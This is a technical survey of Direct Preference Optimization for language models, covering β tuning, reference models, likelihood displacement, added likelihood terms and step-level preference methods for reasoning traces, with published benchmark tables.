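The most thorough comparison of β values comes from Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model and Tulu 2, on 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to its own on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, correcting for length. The last column of this table gives the share of held-out pairs in which the trained Mistral model assigned the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

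| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Mistral ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 61% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Broken output | 70% |

The best β values were five to ten times smaller than the usual 0.1, but both models got worse when β was reduced slightly further. The last column shows the effect of the odds rule. Before DPO, Mistral gave the rejected response the higher probability in most pairs. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but the model's own probabilities ranked them no better than chance because the learned preference was too weak to reverse the reference odds.

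Liu and colleagues also found that a small β produced extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. A drop of 10 in a token's log-probability makes it about 22,000 times less likely, and the KL penalty does little to prevent this because it applies to the response as a whole. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, so the trained models wrote longer answers. At the best setting, Mistral's average length rose from 205 to 359. The benchmark measures preference, not whether the extra text was true, but Min and colleagues found that precision drops later in a response, so the extra text may be less accurate.

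The best β also depends on how much the two responses in each pair differ in quality. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the Anthropic dialogue dataset. The first kept the original pairs, whose responses are close in quality. The second used rejected responses written by a small fine-tuned model, which made the differences much larger. On the close pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with larger differences, a higher β helped. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting at low β, because the model has little to learn from an obvious difference but keeps learning from it for too long.

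Their method adjusts β for each batch of pairs:

β_batch = β_0 · [1 + α(M_batch − M_0)]

Here M_batch is the average difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses in the batch, M_0 is a running average of that difference, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Batches of easy pairs get a larger β. Wu and colleagues adjust β for whole batches because setting it for each pair made training unstable. If their finding carries over to reasoning, a trace and a corrected copy that differ in one date would count as a close pair and need a small β.

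*Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) found that on mathematical reasoning, a higher β made DPO more stable and often allowed a higher learning rate, while a lower β could reach a higher peak accuracy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but a large β also prevents it from getting close to the best policy. It proposes a different penalty, based on chi-squared divergence, that can avoid overfitting at a small β.

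Very few studies vary β and measure hallucination. Huang and colleagues did so with their factual questions, after a single epoch on 3,000 pairs:

| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| β = 0.2 | 1,595 | 47.4% |
| β = 0.1 | 1,630 | 47.2% |
| β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% |

Errors rose slightly as β decreased, with 106 more at the smallest β than at the largest, or 0.5% of the questions. Two DPO runs in the paper with apparently identical settings differ by 11 errors, so the overall trend is probably real, but the 20-error improvement at β = 0.2 may be noise. The pairs came from a general dataset in which GPT-4 had rated responses for overall quality, so there was little reason to expect DPO to improve accuracy. A large β probably helped here by keeping the model close to where it started. If the pairs were chosen for truthfulness, the same β could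 limit useful changes.

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used pairs that target hallucination to train a model that answers questions about images. Its variant of DPO sets the correct image against several wrong ones. The best balance of quality and hallucination rate came with β between 0.45 and 0.75, dozens of times higher than the best values for Mistral and Tulu 2, so a good β for one project may not suit another.

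No published study appears to vary β and count false or ungrounded steps in reasoning traces. The length of a trace changes the effect of a given β, so the results on images and short factual questions may not hold for reasoning traces.

### Replacing, updating or dropping the reference model

The DPO loss works with any reference model that can assign probabilities to the responses. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger ones, a newer Mistral model that scored 20.6 on the same benchmark and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 34.4. The older Mistral scored 16.3 with itself as the reference, 20.3 with the newer Mistral, and only 15.4 with Llama 3. Tulu 2, which comes from the Llama family, showed the opposite pattern. Its score rose slightly with Llama 3, from 10.5 to 11.2, and fell to 7.9 with the newer Mistral.

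Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. With such a reference, the best β was 1, about 50 to 100 times higher than before. This fits the odds rule, since a developer has more reason to stay close to a better reference. But Mistral's score of 20.3 was still slightly below the reference model's, so using the stronger model directly would have worked as well.

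Another option is to update the reference model during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes two versions of trust region DPO (TR-DPO). The soft version blends a small fraction of the current policy's weights into the reference model at every step. The hard version replaces the reference model with the current policy after a fixed number of steps.

Updating the reference during training works like lowering β gradually, and it compounds mistakes in the labels in the same way. If each round of training reaches its optimum in the Shelley example at β = 1, the odds rule implies that the first round raises the share of good traces from 20% to 40%. A second round, with the 40% model as the reference, raises it to 65%, the same share that a single round at β = 0.5 would reach. The TR-DPO paper reports one clear benefit of updating the reference. TR-DPO lowered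 the probability of responses unlike those in the data, which standard DPO had raised, and it raised the probability of the chosen responses.

Some methods drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation. The simplest deletes π_ref from the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. After training, the odds of one trace over another are exp(reward gap / β), so a fluent trace and a garbled one with the same reward would be equally likely. In their experiment, this version scored 12.8, against 16.3 for DPO at its best β, and its answers were twice as long.

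Practical reference-free methods therefore add some other restraint. *SimPO* (2024) scores each response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to win by a set amount γ. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes it, the reward is

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. A model generates text from these same probabilities, so SimPO gives no credit for merely improving on the reference. If the chosen trace ends up at −119.5 and an equally long rejected one at −118.5, SimPO treats the pair as wrongly ordered, whatever the reference model's values were.

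*ORPO* (2024) combines supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. Liu and colleagues cite a score of 14.7 for it, which is higher than DPO's score at β = 0.1 but lower than its score at β = 0.01. Comparisons between DPO and other methods therefore mean little unless β is tuned.

The evidence on factual errors favours keeping the reference model. After one epoch on the same 3,000 pairs, Huang and colleagues' SimPO model, which was trained without a reference, made 1,687 confident errors and answered 45.4% of questions correctly. Their DPO model made 1,641 and answered 47.1% correctly. The comparison covers only one model and one setting of γ, and neither method improved on the original model.

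### Corrections the model would not write itself

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO learns poorly from preference pairs in which the rejected response is one the model wrote and the preferred response is an expert's correction of its hallucinations. The corrected version is often off-policy, meaning that the reference model would be very unlikely to write it, and the KL penalty discourages the trained model from producing such responses.

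For example, suppose the model's own hallucinated response has a log-probability of −60 and the expert's correction has −90. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the odds rule adds 10 to the difference of −30, leaving −20. Even at the optimum, the correction is about 500 million times less likely than the hallucinated response. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls by over 90% by the time the margin reaches 30, where the two responses become equally likely.

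Yang and colleagues go further and say that DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy response. That would be true if the reference model gave the response a probability of exactly zero, but a neural network never does. Their claim is compatible with Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' result that one-sided labels outweigh any KL penalty, because the two describe different stages of training. With unlimited steps, the margin would grow until the correction became more likely than the original response. In a run of a few epochs, the gradient shrinks toward zero long before that happens.

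Their remedy, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), changes the reference model. It has four steps:

1. The model describes a set of images.
2. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, marks the hallucinated sentences and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected descriptions, along with good descriptions from an existing dataset, makes both kinds more probable.
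4. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting point and the reference model for DPO, with β = 0.1.

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues similarly recommended fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO if the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable.

The DPO step in OPA-DPO also has a modified loss. It puts more weight on the sentences GPT-4V marked, adds pairs that contrast the real image with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are masked, and discourages the chosen response from becoming less likely.

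Yang and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes images, with 4,800 training examples. These are the hallucination rates on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object annotations:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 12.8% |

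Combining fine-tuning with DPO cut hallucination by well over half in both models. Fine-tuning alone accounts for much of this, so the totals don't prove that it made DPO more effective. The relevant comparison is how much DPO removes with and without fine-tuning. On the 13B model, DPO removed 4 points without fine-tuning and 9 points after it, which supports the theory. On the 7B model, DPO removed about 12 points either way, though that is a larger share of the 23 points left after fine-tuning than of the original 35.

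Measurements of the models' probabilities give more direct support. Yang and colleagues took 200 descriptions that GPT-4V had heavily revised and checked how likely each model was to write them. DPO alone barely changed their probability, while fine-tuning followed by DPO raised it considerably. The average KL divergence per token from the original 7B model was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.371 after both steps. Fine-tuning alone accounted for 0.276. DPO therefore moved the model only a short distance in either case, and fine-tuning was mainly responsible for making the corrections more likely.

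The paper also compares OPA-DPO with earlier methods, though they used different data. HA-DPO, which trains on expert corrections without fine-tuning on them first, had a hallucination rate of 35.6% on the 7B model, no better than before training. POVID, which plants artificial errors in the rejected responses, had a rate of 34.3%. The odds rule may explain this result, since the model would rarely have written those errors anyway, and making them rarer changes little. RLAIF-V, which takes both responses from the model itself, reached 16.2% with 16,000 examples. It beat OPA-DPO on another benchmark, MMHal-Bench, with a hallucination rate of 38% against 45%. However, both responses in an RLAIF-V pair may contain the same hallucination, and then the pair can't teach the model to avoid it.

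Part of OPA-DPO's improvement comes from the model mentioning fewer objects. The share of annotated objects that the 7B model mentioned fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, the precision of its "yes" answers rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered "yes" less often.

If the KL penalty blocks the corrections, a much smaller β should also help, without the extra fine-tuning step. The main experiments all use β = 0.1, so they can't show whether that step is better than a smaller β or only safer.

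## Why can the loss fall while the good trace becomes less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the good and rejected traces, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected trace's probability falls by a larger factor.

In this table of log-probabilities, run A is the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1, and run B is another way the same training could end:

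| | Chosen trace | Rejected trace | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −118 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Run A | −115 | −125 | 12 | 0.263 |
| Run B | −130 | −140 | 12 | 0.263 |

Run A makes the chosen trace about 150 times more likely, while run B makes it about 22,000 (e^10) times less likely. Both runs have the same loss and the same weight on the pair's gradient, so nothing in DPO pushes run B back towards run A.

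The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the DPO loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero.

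### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to 1, so if both traces become less likely, other outputs must become more likely. The two traces in the example started with less than 1 part in 10^51 of the total probability, so the drop in their probability hardly matters. The worry is that the same weight changes also affect the many other traces that share their steps, including correct ones.

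Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses while they trained a small Qwen model on chat data. Under DPO it declined steadily, so probability was moving to responses in neither half of the pair. These could be correct answers in other words or errors that no grader had ever seen. (They trained for 100 epochs on 1% of the dataset to make the dynamics visible, which is far more repetition than a normal run.)

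Some of the lost probability goes to the answers that were already most likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this as the squeezing effect, and *SPS* (2026) analyses it for online reinforcement learning. Suppose a model's probabilities for Mary Shelley's birth year are 70% for 1798, 20% for 1797 (the correct year), 9% for 1795 and 1% for 1796, and a gradient step pushes 1796 down. The step also raises the score of every other year in proportion to its current probability, so 1798 gains most. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The correct year has become less likely, and 1798, a wrong year that was not the rejected answer, has become more likely.

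In DPO, the upward push on the chosen trace cancels this side effect wherever both traces have the same preceding text. After the traces diverge, their preceding text differs, so only the downward push acts in the rejected trace's contexts.

### Why similar traces are a hard case

Two traces for the same problem often share most of their tokens. In the 2024 paper *Smaug*, Arka Pal and colleagues suggested that training on pairs with such a small edit distance causes DPO to lower the probability of the chosen response.

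The Shelley traces show how this can happen. Both begin "Mary Shelley, born", and this opening has the same probability in each, so it cancels out of the margin and can become less likely without raising the loss. At the year, DPO raises the probability of 1797 and lowers that of 1796. Both traces then include "1817", and the loss falls if this becomes more likely after "1797 + 20 =" or less likely after "1796 + 20 =". These contexts differ by one digit, so many changes to the weights will move both probabilities in the same direction.

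Suppose the model gives the token 1817 a probability of 95% after the correct year and 10% after the wrong one. A change that lowers the token's score by 1 in both contexts cuts these to 87% and 4%. The log-probability falls by 0.08 in the chosen trace and by 0.93 in the rejected one, so the margin grows by 0.85. The loss falls, but the model is now more likely to get the sum wrong after the correct year. A network can learn to treat the two contexts differently, but it can also lower the loss without doing so.

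*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of this coupling in real solutions. Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions to maths problems also made incorrect solutions more likely, and their probability stayed close to that of the correct ones.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen even with one-word replies. They gave each model a statement and trained it on that single prompt to prefer one reply over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

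They explain this geometrically. A model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training on this pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction can favour an unrelated or opposite word.

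For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, then

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on sets of 512 chat pairs with different levels of similarity. Ranking the sets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement, and training on pairs with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, which counts against Pal and colleagues' explanation, although ordinary chat data probably contain few pairs that differ as little as a trace and a copy with one date corrected.

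The score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive. This could be a problem for reasoning data that pair a concise correct trace with a long, rambling one.

In one safety experiment, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals, so a second model chose which one to prefer. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model had written all the replies itself, so on-policy data did not prevent displacement.

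Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores solved the problem and increased refusals more than adding an imitation term to the loss did. The same solution may not work for reasoning data, because filtering out similar pairs could remove those that differ in a single faulty step, which are the pairs that show most precisely what went wrong.

### Adding a likelihood term

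The other remedy is to change the loss so that the chosen trace has to stay likely. Pal and colleagues' version, DPO-Positive (DPOP), subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. With r̂ for the implicit reward, the loss on a pair is

L_DPOP = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − λ · max(0, −r̂(x, y_w)))

In run A the chosen trace has become more likely, so DPOP adds no penalty and the loss stays at 0.263. In run B the chosen trace has an implicit reward of −1, and with λ = 1 the penalty raises the loss to 0.598. DPOP can therefore distinguish the two runs. Cho and colleagues object that it only keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely and does little to make it more likely. In their toy experiment, with four possible responses per prompt, some responses outside the pair still gained probability under DPOP.

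A more common choice is to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning, on the chosen trace. Pang and colleagues used

L = L_DPO − α · log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w|

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen trace and α sets the strength of the term. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and Pang and colleagues paired solutions that had the right final answer with solutions that had a wrong one, up to ten pairs per problem. They trained on these pairs with α = 1 and β = 0.1, then repeated the process with the new model as both the writer and the reference. They did the same for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

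| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with NLL, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with NLL, last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

In a fair test, a single round on the same pairs, the NLL term added 11 points on GSM8K, 2 on ARC and 5 on MATH. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before DPO was not a substitute for the term, because on GSM8K and MATH the DPO stage then removed much or all of the gain from fine-tuning.

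Displacement explains only part of the NLL term's benefit. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the NLL term. On ARC and MATH, their likelihood rose slightly under plain DPO, yet the NLL term still helped. Imitating correct solutions is useful in itself, and on MATH it accounts for most of the improvement.

All these scores measure final answers. On ARC, a random guess is right about a quarter of the time, so some chosen traces must have reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The NLL term raises the probability of those traces too.

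### Does the fix work on long traces?

Pang and colleagues' solutions were short by current standards. The best direct test on a modern reasoning model is *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to reason more briefly. In one comparison, the chosen trace was the shortest correct one, and the rejected trace was either correct but at least 1.5 times as long, or wrong and longer.

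| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens per correct AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.4% | 7,346 |
| DPO | 51.3% | 90.4% | 6,144 |
| DPO with NLL | 55.8% | 92.8% | 6,077 |

Plain DPO damaged the model, and the NLL term repaired the damage without making the traces longer again. Pan and colleagues report that plain DPO lowered the probability of both traces, and blame the small edit distance between them. The length gap may also have contributed, given what Razin and colleagues found about longer rejected responses. The effect is modest, since AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the 4.6-point difference is an average of between one and two problems per run over 16 runs.

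Pan and colleagues also had three language models look for faulty reasoning in the MATH500 traces. Their full method, which combines the NLL term with a better way of building pairs, cut the count by 58%, from 102 to 43. But it also halved the number of steps, so most of the reduction could come from the model writing less.

Other results are less favourable. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning pairs and tested it on GSM8K. It scored 27.5% with DPO, 26.9% with the NLL term, 29.0% with DPOP and 30.0% with their own method, Bounded DPO. Bounded DPO limits how much the loss can fall by making the rejected response less likely. In the simplest case, with one pair, it guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least half its starting probability. These are single runs of a very small model, so the ranking is weak evidence. *Normalized Rewards for Preference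 Optimization* (2026) found that with DPOP or an added SFT term, the implicit reward ranked fewer pairs correctly than with other methods.

The strength of the NLL term also depends on whether it is summed over tokens or divided by length. Cho and colleagues calculate that with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the term's weight on the chosen response is at least ten times DPO's, which is true if the term is a sum. Pang and colleagues divide by length, so for a 200-token solution the NLL weight is 0.005, a tenth of DPO's starting weight of 0.05. For a 3,000-token trace it is 0.0003. A value of α that works on short solutions may therefore be much too weak for long ones.

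Sometimes the chosen traces are poor examples to imitate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes DPO on pairs with a chosen trace from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a rejected trace from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's traces made Olmo worse. DPO, however, raised the 7B model's AIME 2024 score from 69.6% to 74.6%, though its MATH score fell from 94.4% to 92.4%. The useful signal here was the contrast between the traces, and a strong NLL term might well have done harm.

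### When a fall is harmless

The probability of one exact wording can fall even as the probability of reasoning correctly rises. Suppose a model writes each of ten versions of the good Shelley trace 5% of the time, and false traces the other 50%. After training, it writes one of the good versions 82% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. If the chosen trace is among those nine, its probability has fallen from 5% to 1%, but the share of good traces has risen from 50% to 91%.

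Some displacement is even unavoidable. If responses come from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

E[log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes the reference model's own responses resemble them, so their average log-probability then tends to fall whatever DPO does. This fits Pang and colleagues' observation that the drop on GSM8K was larger after such fine-tuning. Even with the drop, plain DPO from the original model raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, so at least some of the lost probability probably went to other correct solutions.

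Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that a slight fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses can even help. In their experiments, two Cohere models performed best in chat when the chosen responses had middling probabilities and outputs were more varied. But on two sets of factual questions, the models did better when the chosen responses were more likely. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that displacement that does no harm in chat could still make a model less accurate on factual questions.

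Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that take little compute to monitor. The first is that the entropy (the spread of probability) among the ten most likely next tokens rises at first and then falls. The second is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens. Both can show that a model is deteriorating, but neither shows whether its claims are becoming false.

Researchers would need to estimate the total probability of all correct traces to tell harmless displacement from harmful. They could sample many traces per prompt before and after training, check every step, and compare the share that are correct throughout. The displacement is harmless if the chosen trace becomes less likely but this share holds steady or rises, and harmful if both fall. In the harmful case, they could also separate the false steps that appear in the rejected traces from those that appear in neither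 trace of the pair, which would show how many errors are new.

A second check is to find where in the trace the probability fell. If a drop of 10 in log-probability is spread evenly over 3,000 tokens, each token becomes about 0.3% less likely, which could reflect only a change of phrasing. The same drop on the birth year alone would cut the probability of 1797 from 90% to 0.004%.

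## Can DPO correct the one faulty step in a long trace?

A wrong trace often starts out right. Take this problem: find the smallest positive integer x for which x + 4609 and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. Here, slightly shortened, is a model's solution:

1. x + 4609 ≡ 2104 (mod 12), where ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder.
2. x ≡ 2104 − 4609 (mod 12).
3. 2104 − 4609 = −2505.
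4. Add 12 until the number is positive: −2505 + 12 · 210 = 30.
5. So x ≡ 30 (mod 12).
6. The smallest positive x is 6.

Since 12 · 210 is 2520, step 4 should give 15, and the answer should be 3. Steps 5 and 6 follow correctly from the wrong number, so the wrong answer comes entirely from the arithmetic error in step 4.

If this trace is the rejected response, ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the three correct steps along with the rest, unless the chosen trace begins with the same words. Such shared openings are rare because developers usually sample the two traces separately. Working out which steps caused the error is called the credit-assignment problem. DPO can partly solve it over many pairs, but in the meantime the model gets worse at steps it had right.

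### Comparing single steps

The example comes from Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, who proposed comparing two versions of one step instead of two whole traces. They build each pair in three stages:

1. The model solves problems with known answers, using a prompt that makes it number its steps. Only solutions with a wrong final answer go forward.
2. GPT-4 or a person reads the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one, step k. This is the rejected step, s_l.
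3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before k. From the continuations that reach the right answer, Lai and colleagues take the first new step as the chosen step, s_w.

Stage 3 can select a false step that happens to lead to the right answer, so the paper recommends that GPT-4 or a person also filter the chosen steps. In the example, the chosen version of step 4 divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to reach 3.

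Write p for the prompt x followed by the correct steps s_1 to s_{k−1}. The loss is then

L = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(s_w|p) / π_ref(s_w|p)) − β log(π_θ(s_l|p) / π_ref(s_l|p)))]

The DPO loss includes only the tokens in the two versions of step 4. Steps 1 to 3 are now part of the prompt, which the loss excludes, and steps 5 and 6 have been removed.

Step-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) therefore object in *Full-Step-DPO* that it is closer to a way of building data than to a step-wise loss. The objection is fair, but keeping the ordinary loss also means that existing DPO code works unchanged. Single steps are short, which should also make β easier to set. Lai and colleagues used β = 0.4 or 0.5, well above the usual 0.1.

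Even a single step contains more than the error. The rejected step 4 uses a sound method, adding a multiple of 12, and its only error is the number 30. The chosen step uses a different method, so training on this pair lowers the probability of both the sound method and the wrong sum.

### What Step-DPO gained

Lai and colleagues trained on 10,000 such pairs. These are their accuracy figures:

| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
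|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8% | 55.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT (7B) | 52.9% | 54.1% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9% | 59.5% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7% | 64.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4% | 70.8% | 92.4% | 94.0% |

Step-DPO's scores are now outdated, since the 7B reasoning model in the ChainPrune experiments gets over 90% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, but the size of its gains is still relevant. It added 1 to 3 points on MATH and 0 to 1.6 on GSM8K, with larger models gaining more. The published MATH score of Qwen2-72B-Instruct was 59.7%, and Lai and colleagues measured 69.4% with their own prompt before any training, so the prompt probably mattered far more than Step-DPO did.

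The Step-DPO paper compares its method with ordinary DPO by training two Qwen2 SFT models on 5,000 pairs of each kind. On MATH, the 7B model reached 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO, and the 72B model reached 62.5% and 64.1%. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so Step-DPO's lead is 40 problems for the 7B model and 80 for the 72B model. The paper also tests how well the trained models' implicit rewards separate preferred outputs from undesirable ones on held-out data. Models trained with ordinary DPO did this poorly, and their reward margin soon stopped growing. This is evidence that step pairs help a model recognise errors, which is a different skill from avoiding them.

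A second comparison varied the source of the corrected step. The 7B model started at 54.8% and scored 55.1% with steps rewritten by GPT-4 and 55.8% with steps it had sampled itself. Lai and colleagues conclude that self-generated data work better than data from humans or GPT-4, but the experiment includes no human-written steps, and the two scores differ by 35 problems. The direction of the difference is consistent with the earlier argument that models learn poorly from off-policy corrections.

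Xu, Mao and colleagues retested Step-DPO on four 7B and 8B models, two of which were the versions Lai and colleagues had released. MATH accuracy rose by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7 points for three models and fell by 0.8 for the fourth. On 272 undergraduate science problems unlike the training data, one model's accuracy dropped from 10.7% to 7.0%. For models of this size, Step-DPO adds about a point of accuracy on familiar problems and may not help on others.

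*CPL* (2024) argues that pairs built around the first error explore too little of the huge space of possible traces, though it acknowledges that they may give more accurate preferences.

### Finding the step without GPT-4

Having GPT-4 or a person read every wrong solution is expensive, so most later methods use cheaper sources of step labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists several, including process reward models (networks trained to score each step) and tree search over possible continuations.

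In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) avoid the search by causing the errors themselves. They take a solution with the right answer, cut it at a random step, and have the model continue from there at a raised temperature, which makes sampling more random. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step to at most 1.4, because a sudden jump produced garbled text. They repeat this until a continuation reaches a wrong answer. The loss compares everything after the cut in the two solutions, so the error lies somewhere in the compared part, though not necessarily in its first step. They mix these pairs with ordinary whole-solution pairs.

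Lu and colleagues also coloured individual tokens by implicit reward, to see which tokens each trained model treated as errors. One solution had wrongly written "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4). The step-controlled model highlighted this expression and the ordinary DPO model did not. This is encouraging, but these are a few selected examples. According to the caption, darker tokens also have a higher reward. Taken literally, this would mean that the error was rewarded, so the colours presumably show something else.

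Full-Step-DPO keeps every step and gives each a weight. A process reward model assigns step i a score r_i between 0 and 1, and the step's share of the gradient is

α_i = exp(γ · r_i) / Σ_j exp(γ · r_j) in the chosen trace

α_i = exp(−γ · r_i) / Σ_j exp(−γ · r_j) in the rejected trace

Training most strongly raises the probability of good steps in the chosen trace and lowers that of bad steps in the rejected trace. The effect is mild because Xu, Mao and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and scores lie between 0 and 1, so the heaviest step in a trace can weigh at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as much as the lightest. The weights also add up to 1 in each trace, so a long trace no longer counts more than a short one. This normalization may explain some of the method's advantage over ordinary DPO.

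The scores come from a reward model trained on crude labels. Xu, Mao and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step with the outcome of its solution. All six steps of the mod-12 trace would get a 0, including the three correct ones. The hope is that the noise averages out, because correct steps appear more often in successful solutions. They also tried labelling steps more carefully, by sampling several continuations from each one, but accuracy changed by only about a point while the computation required rose steeply.

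Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, use repeated sampling to find a pivotal step. They let the model continue many times from each point in a trace and record the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Call that share Q. The advantage of step i is

A_i = Q(after step i) − Q(after step i − 1)

Suppose 40% of continuations from the Shelley prompt reach 1817, and 90% do so once the trace contains "born 1797". The advantage of that step is 0.5. GPO picks the step with the highest advantage and samples a right and a wrong continuation from it, so the two traces differ only after that point. The chosen step is the one that most improved the odds, and it may not be near an error. Yu and colleagues report consistent gains on seven datasets and with five training methods, and prove that under certain assumptions their version of DPO amounts to a form of advantage-weighted reinforcement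 learning.

*HiPO* (Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to separate segments of a response, without locating errors. GPT-4.1 rewrites each response in a set of maths questions and answers as three segments: a restatement of the question, the reasoning, and the final answer. The loss is a weighted sum of a DPO loss for each segment and one for the whole response. The method assumes that every segment of the better response is better than its counterpart in the worse one, which will often be false because a wrong solution can contain an excellent restatement of the question.

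### Changing a few tokens

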